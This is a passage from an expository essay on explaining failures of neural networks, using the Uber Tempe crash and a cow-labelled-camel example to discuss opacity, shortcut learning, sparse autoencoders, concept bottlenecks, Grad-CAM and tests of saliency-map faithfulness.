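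Such a check, using Hekmatnejad and colleagues' one-second rule, could have caught the inconsistent labels before the Tempe crash. The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle one second later. At 3.8 seconds, the label began to alternate, which broke the rule 2.6 seconds before the system recognized an emergency. This analysis relies on hindsight, and the value of an alarm at that point depends on how often labels also alternated for harmless objects. When the programs that Kang and colleagues tested flagged a mistake, the model had usually made one, but most mistakes about objects near a road endanger nobody.

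### A fault of design or of the network?

An engineer might object that the Tempe crash resulted from bad design and has little to do with neural networks. Nobody needs to look inside a network to see that it is a mistake to discard an object's past positions when its label changes. Uber corrected the design with ordinary programming. The revised system keeps an object's history when its label changes, allows for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer suppresses braking.

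The objection is right about the remedy, but the labels came from learned perception. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that the system used machine-learning components to detect and classify objects and to predict their paths. The rule about history did damage mainly because the labels were unsteady, and it made the unsteady labels more harmful, so an explanation of the crash needs to cover both. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) argues more generally for diagnosing faults across the whole system, since modern perception combines learned and conventional parts.

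Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Because that version correctly classified her and predicted her path, the test can't show how much each part contributed, or whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough with the old labels.

### The probable cause and the operator

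The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the agency traced to a poor safety culture
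- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The statement of probable cause does not mention the changing labels, which appear in a separate finding as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage. The agency does not assign legal blame when it determines probable cause.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. In the three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times, including from about six seconds to one second before it. The National Transportation Safety Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had removed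 the second operator from its cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the video from inside them.

Ryan and colleagues argue that the late warning and other shortcomings in Uber's work shifted risk onto the operator. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability.

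### What anyone could have told the operator in time

The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, after the operator had looked up. An alert at the start of the suppression would have given her 1.2 seconds. Volvo's collision warning would have given her 2.5 seconds in the simulation, and an alarm about the changing labels perhaps 3.8. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. If she had taken three seconds again, even the earliest of these warnings would have left her less than a second to brake, though she might have reacted faster to a more urgent sound.

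An explanation from the system would not have helped the safety driver. Understanding "object ahead, classification unstable" takes longer than looking up at the road, where she would have seen a woman with a bicycle.

The car itself could have acted on the warning. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that it could probably have slowed down safely while it resolved the uncertainty, since there were no other cars on the road. In traffic, however, unexpected slowing could cause more rear-end collisions. Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

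The reasons for the crash emerged only in the investigation. The preliminary report, as summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. A survey published in 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, still describes emergency braking as disabled. The later reports describe more complicated rules that let the system brake hard if that would prevent a crash. Investigators learned this, and the rule about tracking history, partly from data that Uber supplied. The records also contradicted the operator's statement that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash.

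The front camera's video alone would have been misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests. In a police test there, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

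The investigators could explain much less about the labels. Their automation report links the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk, while the final report cites the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither report explains why the system labeled one woman with a bicycle as "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". Fifteen months after the crash, Uber's director of product safety engineering still listed "Perception Uncertainty and Capability" and explainability among the field's safety challenges (Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*).

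## Opacity: why the network's computation does not supply a reason

More data would not necessarily have helped the Tempe investigators to explain the changing labels. Even a full printout of a network's weights and activations would be unreadable, as Sheh and Monteath point out, and a simple case makes it clearer why. (Activations are the numbers that a network's units compute for a particular image, and a unit is one of the many small sums that make up a layer.)

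Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "camel". Like one common transformer, it computes each class score as a weighted sum of 768 features. Apart from a constant, the lead of "camel" over "cow" is then

lead = Σ (camel weight for feature i − cow weight for feature i) × value of feature i

An engineer can sort the 768 products and might find that feature 412 contributed the most, 0.7 points of a lead of 2.1. This account of the last layer is exact, but it isn't a reason, because nobody knows what feature 412 stands for. Its value comes from sums in the previous layer, which depend on earlier layers, and so on back to the pixels.

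*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) gives an exact account of a ReLU network's output in terms of its input. The method uses the same linear regions that make such a network's confidence grow far from the training data. It records which units are above zero for a given input and writes an inequality for each unit that holds as long as the unit stays on the same side of zero. It then adds inequalities that require the winning output to exceed every other output, and removes any inequality that the rest already imply.

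The researchers designed the method for networks that control autonomous systems. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each inequality could involve 150,528 pixel values, and none would include a concept such as "sand". The list of inequalities would also apply to only one region. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, although many combinations of active and inactive units can't occur.

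### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. A company may keep its system secret, the reader may lack the skill to read code, or the system's scale and form may defeat even a skilled reader with full access. The person who took the beach photograph may face all three at once. A court order could end the secrecy, and an expert could supply the skill, but the expert would still have to make sense of the 768 products. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, argue that the best strategy for making a system transparent varies, and this case supports their argument.

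What the expert still lacks depends on what counts as understanding a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three notions that researchers had often run together:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, does roughly 4 billion multiplications per photograph. At one per second, the beach photograph would take more than a century.
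- A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The classifier passes this test at the pixels but fails it at feature 412.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, so a second training run on the same pictures might produce a network that gets the cow right, or one that gets it wrong for a different reason.

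Simple kinds of model aren't automatically easier to interpret. Lipton points out that nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind either, and that its weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immunodeficiency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts readable models by Lipton's notions, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

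In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel objects that working through one calculation is not enough to make a whole model transparent. A program may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately produces an error message, while the rest stays obscure. Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data.

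For the beach photograph, an engineer can get a good deal of structural transparency, because the code consists of standard layers and every activation is traceable. Run transparency might reveal a mundane cause, such as a loading program that swapped the red and blue values. One of Creel's examples is a balloon-borne telescope in which cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data. If the run was in order, the engineer still lacks functional transparency, because they know the procedure that trained the network but not the rule it learned for telling camels from cows. The Tempe investigators similarly had a record of the run but not the rule the classifier used to choose its labels.

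### Mixed features and shortcuts

A learned rule is hard to find partly because a network's units don't match things people have words for. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues note in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) that several units can encode the same thing and that one unit can encode several things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic.

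Suppose that sand in a photograph adds 2 to unit A and 1 to unit B, while fur adds 1 to A and 2 to B. A high value in A could come from either. Someone who knows the pattern can still recover both amounts, since sand is (2A − B)/3 and fur is (2B − A)/3. Each feature corresponds to a combination of units, which researchers call a direction. But suppose the same two units also represent water, which adds 3 to each. If A and B are both 3, the photograph may show sand and fur, or only water. When there are more features than units, the activations alone are not enough to determine what is in the picture.

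Even if someone had named every feature, the learned rule might be one that nobody thought to look for. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures that researchers had studied separately come from shortcuts. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. Nothing in the training data could have ruled out this rule, or the rule of counting white pixels, which would also have worked because the moons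 were smaller.

Photographs also contain shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognized cows on grass but not in unexpected places such as a beach, and X-ray classifiers have similarly relied on hospital markings. If most camels in the training data stood on sand, a network could label an image "camel" because of the sand. People would probably think to check the background, but they are less likely to think of the fine patterns, almost invisible to the human eye, that also work as shortcuts.

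Geirhos and colleagues attribute such surprises to a "same strategy assumption", the belief that a machine that performs like a person must do the task in the same way. Researchers have also made this mistake about animals. Experimenters discovered that some rats were smelling the paint in a maze they had appeared to navigate by telling colours apart.

### Same behaviour, different evidence

If the star-and-moon network had learned shapes instead of positions, it would have done equally well on the ordinary test pictures. Models with the same behaviour can rely on different evidence, so behaviour alone does not determine the explanation. This problem is called non-identifiability. Sheh and Monteath compare it to drawing a curve through a single data point. Infinitely many curves pass through the point, just as infinitely many explanations fit a given decision, but only one explanation matches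 the process behind the decision.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, investigated how much this matters in practice. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained a small add-on for each one to predict the average rating. They repeated this training ten times per network, with different random starting values and different splits of the images.

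They then made heatmaps using Grad-CAM, LIME, and a method that masks small patches of the image and measures how the prediction changes. LIME instead masks random combinations of larger segments and fits a simple linear model to the results.

| Network | Correlation with people's ratings | The same after removing the effect of image quality | Agreement among its own ten Grad-CAM heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
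| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

People's authenticity ratings are noisy, which limits any model's correlation with them to about 0.82. VGG19 predicted these ratings somewhat better than EfficientNetB3, but almost entirely by tracking image quality. That works because people tend to rate sharp, clean images as authentic, and quality and authenticity ratings have a correlation of 0.84. The prediction scores alone did not show this difference between the models.

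Heatmaps from the same network mostly agreed with each other. Between networks, agreement was low to moderate for Grad-CAM. For patch masking, it was close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35. Agreement was similarly low for LIME.

A network's ten versions agree partly because they share the same frozen weights and differ only in the add-on. Disagreement between networks is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the heatmap methods. LIME's linear models, for instance, accounted for only about 40% to 60% of the variation in the predictions they were meant to explain.

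The six networks also behaved differently from one another. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 versions, the correlation with people's ratings rose to 0.73, which would have been unlikely if the networks had all made the same mistakes. The finding about image quality is therefore better evidence of non-identifiability than the heatmaps are.

Researchers still dispute even a well-known claim about what networks rely on. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard classifiers rely on texture and largely ignore shape, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a 2025 paper by Burgert and colleagues that rejects the claim.

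Non-identifiability limits what anyone can infer from a network's behaviour alone. But the network that labelled the cow a camel relied on some evidence, and examining its activations may show which evidence it used.

### Searching a trained network for readable parts

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features mixed together in a layer's activations. It usually works like this:

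1. An encoder turns the activations a into a longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activations from z. Each entry in the list has its own fixed pattern of activations, and the decoder multiplies each pattern by its entry and adds up the results.
3. Training minimizes ‖a − rebuilt a‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ| over many images. The first term penalizes poor rebuilding, and the second penalizes the use of many entries.
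4. Researchers look at the images on which an entry is highest and guess what it stands for.

In the example with two units, the entries would ideally be sand, fur and water. When A and B are both 3, the penalty is lower for water alone than for sand and fur together, because only one entry is active. Water is probably the right interpretation if sand and fur rarely occur together, but it is wrong for a photograph of a furry animal on dry sand.

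The setting λ has no correct value either. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chose it by inspecting the resulting features. This is a sensible way to get readable features, but it makes their readability weaker evidence about how the network works.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested the features more directly. It evaluated how far individual features respond to a single thing, and it applied the autoencoders to the vision part of such models to steer the text they write. Steering is better evidence than a set of matching pictures because it tests whether a feature affects the output. But a feature that can change an answer when someone turns it up may have played no part in the answer to a particular photograph.

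The results for CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, are less encouraging. Many vision-language models use CLIP to process images. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that when researchers trained autoencoders on the shared space, most features responded only to images or only to text. A feature for sand in photographs would then usually be separate from any feature for the word "sand".

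Someone still has to name the features, and a large network may have many thousands. Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens automates the job. For each unit, it collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. A model such as CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and SemanticLens averages the vectors. On ImageNet, 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average. An engineer can then type "sand" and find the units whose average vectors are most similar to the vector for that word. Separate relevance scores estimate how much each unit contributed to a given label, so the engineer can check whether the "sand" units contributed to "camel".

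The engineer can also list the concepts the classifier should and should not use. SemanticLens compares every unit with both lists and picks out the units that match neither. This can help find shortcuts nobody anticipated, unlike older tools that test only for concepts someone already has in mind.

However, the names are only as good as CLIP, which is an opaque network that also fails. An average also describes a polysemantic unit badly. If half of a unit's images show sand and half show fur, the average lies between the two and may be closest to the word for something else. Dreyer and colleagues include a measure of polysemanticity that can flag such units. They worked with single units, but their method can also name the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

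### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She argued that an explanation added afterwards can't be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also argued that if many different models predict about equally well (non-identifiability), a readable one may well be among them, so readability need not reduce accuracy.

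The argument about faithfulness proves less than it seems to, because Woods and colleagues' inequalities are exact for a single input and do not replace the network. However, a person can't read them. The argument about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. A single pixel means very little, so a readable image classifier first has to compute meaningful quantities from the pixels. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power without a good reason, and Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, focuses on an algorithm's reliability instead of its readability.

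A concept bottleneck model produces such quantities by passing every decision through a list of named concepts. Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in 2020. It works in four steps:

1. The developers choose concepts, such as "hump" and "horns", and people label the training images with them.
2. A neural network learns to output a value between 0 and 1 for each concept.
3. A simpler model, often a weighted sum, computes the class scores from these values alone.
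4. A user who notices a wrong value can correct it, and the simpler model recomputes the label.

Suppose the lead of "camel" over "cow" is 4 × hump − 3 × horns − 1. For the beach photograph, the network outputs 0.9 for "hump" and 0.2 for "horns", which gives a lead of 2.0 and the label "camel". A user who sees no hump can set that value to 0. The lead becomes −1.6, and the label changes to "cow". The user now knows that the system mislabeled the photograph because it detected a hump. But the user still cannot tell why it detected one, because a neural network computes the concept values. That network may have learned to output a high value for "hump" whenever an animal stands on sand.

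How much accuracy a bottleneck model loses depends on the task. On photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model had an error rate of about 20%, compared with 17% to 18% for standard networks. When they trained the model's two parts separately, the error rate was about 24%. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the standard ones. Developers also have to pay for the concept labels. The bird model used 112 concepts, and few other image collections have labels for nearly that many.

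Critics also object that information can leak past the bottleneck. The value for "hump" can be any number between 0 and 1, so its decimals can carry information unrelated to humps. For example, it might be 0.91 for animals on sand and 0.94 for animals on grass, and the simpler model could use the difference.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their bottleneck had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. For digits other than 4 and 5, both concepts are false and should not help, but the model still did clearly better than chance. Rounding each concept's value to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage, but it can also lower accuracy.

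*Sparse CLIP* makes the model readable from the start by building sparsity into CLIP's own training, whereas other researchers train an autoencoder afterwards. It reports that the resulting features respond to both images and text and that the model performs competitively, although readability and accuracy are commonly thought to conflict. Nobody has to choose or label concepts in advance, but the features therefore come without names, as feature 412 did, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

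## What makes an account of a failure an explanation

Suppose an engineer works out that feature 412, the largest contributor to the mistaken "camel" label, stands for sand. "The network chose 'camel' because of the sand" sounds like an explanation, but removing feature 412 from the last layer's sum would not have prevented the mistake. The feature contributed 0.7 points to a lead of 2.1, so "camel" would still have beaten "cow" by 1.4 points without it.

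An explanation of a failure has to show why the system produced the wrong output rather than the right one. It must give a standard for which output was right, identify a cause that favoured the wrong one, and state what would have changed the result.

### Contrast and selection

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller (2017) drew this conclusion in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* from more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative, which people often leave unsaid, is called the foil. Miller's example is a woman who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain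 that just as well.

The same is true of the cow on the beach. Its four legs raise the score for "camel", which helps explain why the network did not answer "car", but they can't explain why it did not answer "cow" if they raise that score just as much. Any feature with equal weights for the two classes cancels out of the formula for the lead, so a contrast makes the answer shorter as well as more relevant. Miller notes that one can explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" by pointing to the animal's six legs and leaving out its wings and eyes.

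The comparison can also be between two pictures or two moments. One could ask why the network misidentified this cow but recognised another cow on a beach, or why the Tempe system first labelled Elaine Herzberg a vehicle and later a bicycle. Anyone who calls an output a failure is already comparing it with a better one, so it matters little here that some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. They deny it because a curious person may only want to know how something came about.

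In Miller's account, the foil is whatever the questioner expected, which can be wrong. For example, a radiologist who mistakenly sees a fracture may ask why the software missed it. An explanation of a failure needs a correct foil, and people can disagree about which foil is correct. The label "bicycle" is arguably acceptable for a woman pushing a bicycle, but the prediction that she would travel along the left lane was wrong by any standard.

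People also rarely want the complete cause. They select one or two causes from many, and biases affect their choice. A printout of every step that led to an output is therefore only material for an explanation, and Miller doubts that lay users could turn it into one. Statistics don't satisfy people unless they also hear what causes the pattern. Selection is unavoidable, but it lets people choose whichever true cause suits them. The operator's distraction and the rule about tracking history both contributed to the Tempe crash, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation about the operator.

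### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. "Because of the sand" is plausible before anyone has examined the network, since most people associate camels with deserts. Miller, like Sheh and Monteath, thinks a convincing explanation may sometimes be more useful than the true one. Miller also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means arguing that the decision was good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A heatmap that makes a mistake look reasonable may only be a justification.

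An explanation can be faithful to a model without being complete. The statement "With grass in place of the sand, the network outputs 'cow'" leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can be true. Selvaraju and colleagues confuse faithfulness with completeness when they say that faithfulness trades off against interpretability because a fully faithful explanation could be the entire description of the model.

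An explanation can also be faithful and contrastive but still unreadable. Woods and colleagues designed a method that answers "why not?" questions about ReLU networks. It starts in the linear region that contains the input and moves through neighbouring regions until it reaches one where the network outputs the foil. The aim is to find the smallest set of inequalities that separates the two outputs. If the network is a controller with a few meaningful inputs, such as speed and distance, a person might understand and use these inequalities. For a photograph, they would again be about pixel values.

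An explanation that is true of one output may not hold for others. In Ferdous's experiment, severe darkening turned at least 77 of a small model's 99 right answers into wrong ones. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that darkening caused those errors. It doesn't prove that darkness caused the model's mistake on some other dark photograph, which it might have got wrong in daylight too. Conversely, if a network labels one cow a "camel" when it is on sand, that does not establish that the network generally relies on sand.

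### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM's arithmetic is simple enough to check against these requirements. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class and take its score y, before softmax.
2. Take the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, a standard network, each map has 14 by 14 positions.
3. For each map, compute how fast y would change if the value at each position rose slightly. These rates are the gradients. Their average over all Z positions is the map's weight:

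   αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and use ReLU to set negative values to zero:

   heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

5. Stretch the result to the size of the photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserve their positions. The method needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, whereas masking the image patch by patch takes a separate run for every patch.

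Take a layer with two maps of 2 by 2 positions. The first responds to legs and is active at the top left, [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The second responds to open sea and is active at the bottom right, [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. For "camel", suppose that their weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]

and ReLU turns this into [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. The sea counted against "camel" as strongly as the legs counted for it, but the negative evidence has disappeared. The heatmap has the same zero for the sea as for the two corners where both maps were empty.

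Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values from their heatmaps because these probably belong to other classes in the picture, and because heatmaps without this step were worse at locating objects. This makes sense for finding an object such as a camel, but it removes half of the comparison needed to explain a mistake. They do offer a variant that reverses the signs of the weights to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. They also compare heatmaps for the wrong and right classes on misclassified photographs.

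Comparing the heatmaps for "camel" and "cow" may not reveal the difference between the classes. Grad-CAM works for any quantity that has a gradient, so one can also apply it to the "camel" score minus the "cow" score.

| Heatmap for | Weight of legs | Weight of sea | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Camel" | 0.5 | −0.25 | [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]] | [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]] |
| "Cow" | 0.5 | −0.5 | [[0.5, 0], [0, −1]] | [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]] |
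| Evidence against "camel" | −0.5 | 0.25 | [[−0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] | [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]] |
| "Camel" rather than "cow" | 0 | 0.25 | [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]] | [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]] |

The ordinary heatmaps for "camel" and "cow" are identical, and both mark the legs. But "camel" scores higher only because the sea lowers the score for "cow" more. Only the heatmap for the difference between the two scores answers the contrastive question of why the system chose "camel" rather than "cow".

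Even that heatmap shows where the network responded but not why. It marks the corner with the sea, but the network may have responded to the colour, the waves or the horizon, and the heatmap can't show how training connected any of these with camels. In the revised paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tried to add words by using another method to name the units in the last convolutional layer. They listed the names of the five units with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. For a picture that a network had mislabelled "rope bridge", the important concepts were water and bridge. Those words explain why the network chose some kind of bridge, but not why it chose a rope bridge when there was no rope.

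Grad-CAM also produces a heatmap for any answer one asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a model a photograph of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour. The heatmap for "red" marked the lower part, the one for "yellow" marked the cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. All three look sensible, so a sensible-looking heatmap is poor evidence that the model's answer is right.

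"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tests how faithful heatmaps are to the model by masking patches of 2,510 images, measuring how the class scores change, and comparing the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for three older methods. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the four, but it is still low on a scale where 1 means the same ranking.

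For a harder test, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows, because the weights that would have carried their information were fixed at zero. It still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction. The researchers then gave it pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. Grad-CAM's heatmaps still highlighted the hidden strip. The square root of the summed squares of the heatmap's values was about 22% as large in the strip as over the whole image.

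The error comes from averaging the gradients. Suppose a map is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and later layers ignore the bottom row, so the gradients are 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both active corners that value. A variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each position by its own gradient, which gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. In the experiments, its heatmaps were always blank in the hidden strip.

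### Randomisation tests

If a heatmap would look the same for a completely different network, it can't explain what this network did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests. In the model test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the data test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

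Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values along the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap to get a sharper picture. Much of that sharpness apparently came from the photograph, since an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures. This was awkward for Selvaraju and colleagues, who had used Guided Grad-CAM in the Grad-CAM paper to study misclassified photographs and had rated it slightly more faithful than plain Grad-CAM, with a correlation of 0.261.

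People could not have settled this by looking at the heatmaps. With integrated gradients, another popular method, a bird remained visible in the heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, but the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero when they counted positive and negative values separately. Grad-CAM passed, but that result also depends on the measure. On one large network, its heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods when the researchers used SSIM, a score for how alike two images look.

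Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures distorted the results of the earlier tests. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, there is nothing else to mark, so the heatmaps for a trained and a random network may agree even when the method works. They pasted small photographs together in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. In their examples, Guided Backprop marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

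Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems:

- Noise gets excellent marks. SSIM depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and random noise doesn't vary together with anything. A noisy method can therefore look more sensitive to the network than a clean one.
- Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no classifier on top of them can respond to it either, whether trained or random. A faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both times, and the test penalizes it for doing so.

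When Binder and colleagues masked parts of images instead, Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients, reversing their order in the randomisation tests. But masking tests have similar weaknesses. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, the tests' results depend on the size of the masked patches, what replaces them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

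Researchers still use the randomisation tests, but with more caution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to detectors. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the model test as a complementary diagnostic and gives an example in which the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. After the researchers randomised the last three layers of a network, one method's heatmaps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but a structural similarity (SSIM) of only about 0.5. The reporting checklist *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for at least one randomisation test, along with separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

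A failed test is a reason to distrust a method on pictures like those tested, but not on every picture. Passing proves even less, since Grad-CAM passed and still marks parts of a picture that the network can't use.

### An audit of explanations for depth errors

Engineers often blame a depth estimator's errors on an object's edge, a shiny surface or a blank wall. These verbal explanations are less vague than a heatmap, but few people test them. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations for eight depth models. In an earlier, unpublished version of the project, they had claimed that each type of network fails in its own way, without testing whether the differences were statistically significant.

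Their audit rescales a model's output to fit depths from a sensor, then compares the two. A pixel counts as a failure if its predicted depth is off by a factor of more than 1.25. The audit groups adjacent failures into regions of at least 25 pixels and uses measurable cues, such as contrast or a jump in depth, to label each region "boundary" (an edge where one object hides another), "thin object", "textureless", "reflection" or "poor lighting". It leaves a region unlabeled if no label scores high enough. The model Depth Anything V2 Small got 97.3% of pixels right on NYU Depth V2, a standard collection of indoor photographs, but still had 6,325 failed regions in 654 images.

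The researchers then tested the labels in four ways. They compared the labels with existing annotations, asked people to label the same regions without seeing the audit's labels, edited images to remove the supposed cause, and used the labels to guide further training.

The table shows how well each label's score separates the regions where annotations support it from the rest, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

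| Label | NYU (photographs) | Hypersim (synthetic) | iBims-1 (laser-scanned rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Thin object | 0.73 | 0.81 | Not testable |
| Reflection | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Textureless | 0.58 | 0.50 | Not testable |

The boundary label did best, but its 0.69 on iBims-1 deserves more weight than its higher scores on NYU and Hypersim. People drew the iBims-1 edges by hand, while the annotations for the other two datasets use the same depth data as the audit's cues, which guarantees some agreement. A single cue, the share of pixels on a depth edge, also scored 0.85 on NYU, so the full label added nothing there. When the researchers tolerated edges misplaced by up to two pixels, only 34% of the failures labelled "boundary" remained. The sensor and the camera may have been slightly misaligned, in which case some of these failures were not the model's.

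The reflection label relied most heavily on gaps in the depth sensor's readings. Mirrors and windows often cause such gaps, which made the label look more convincing than it was. Synthetic scenes have no gaps, and the audit did not apply the label to any of 3,279 regions in them. Yet when the researchers removed shiny highlights from these scenes, depth errors fell more in regions that had contained more of this light, which suggests that reflections do cause errors that the label missed.

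Five people then labelled 300 failed regions. Their consensus agreed with the audit's labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit matched the consensus on 25% of the regions it had labelled, while always guessing the most common answer would have matched on 33%. "Textureless" was the only label that people confirmed more often than its base rate. It had done worst against the annotations on NYU, perhaps because they used all walls and ceilings as a stand-in for textureless surfaces.

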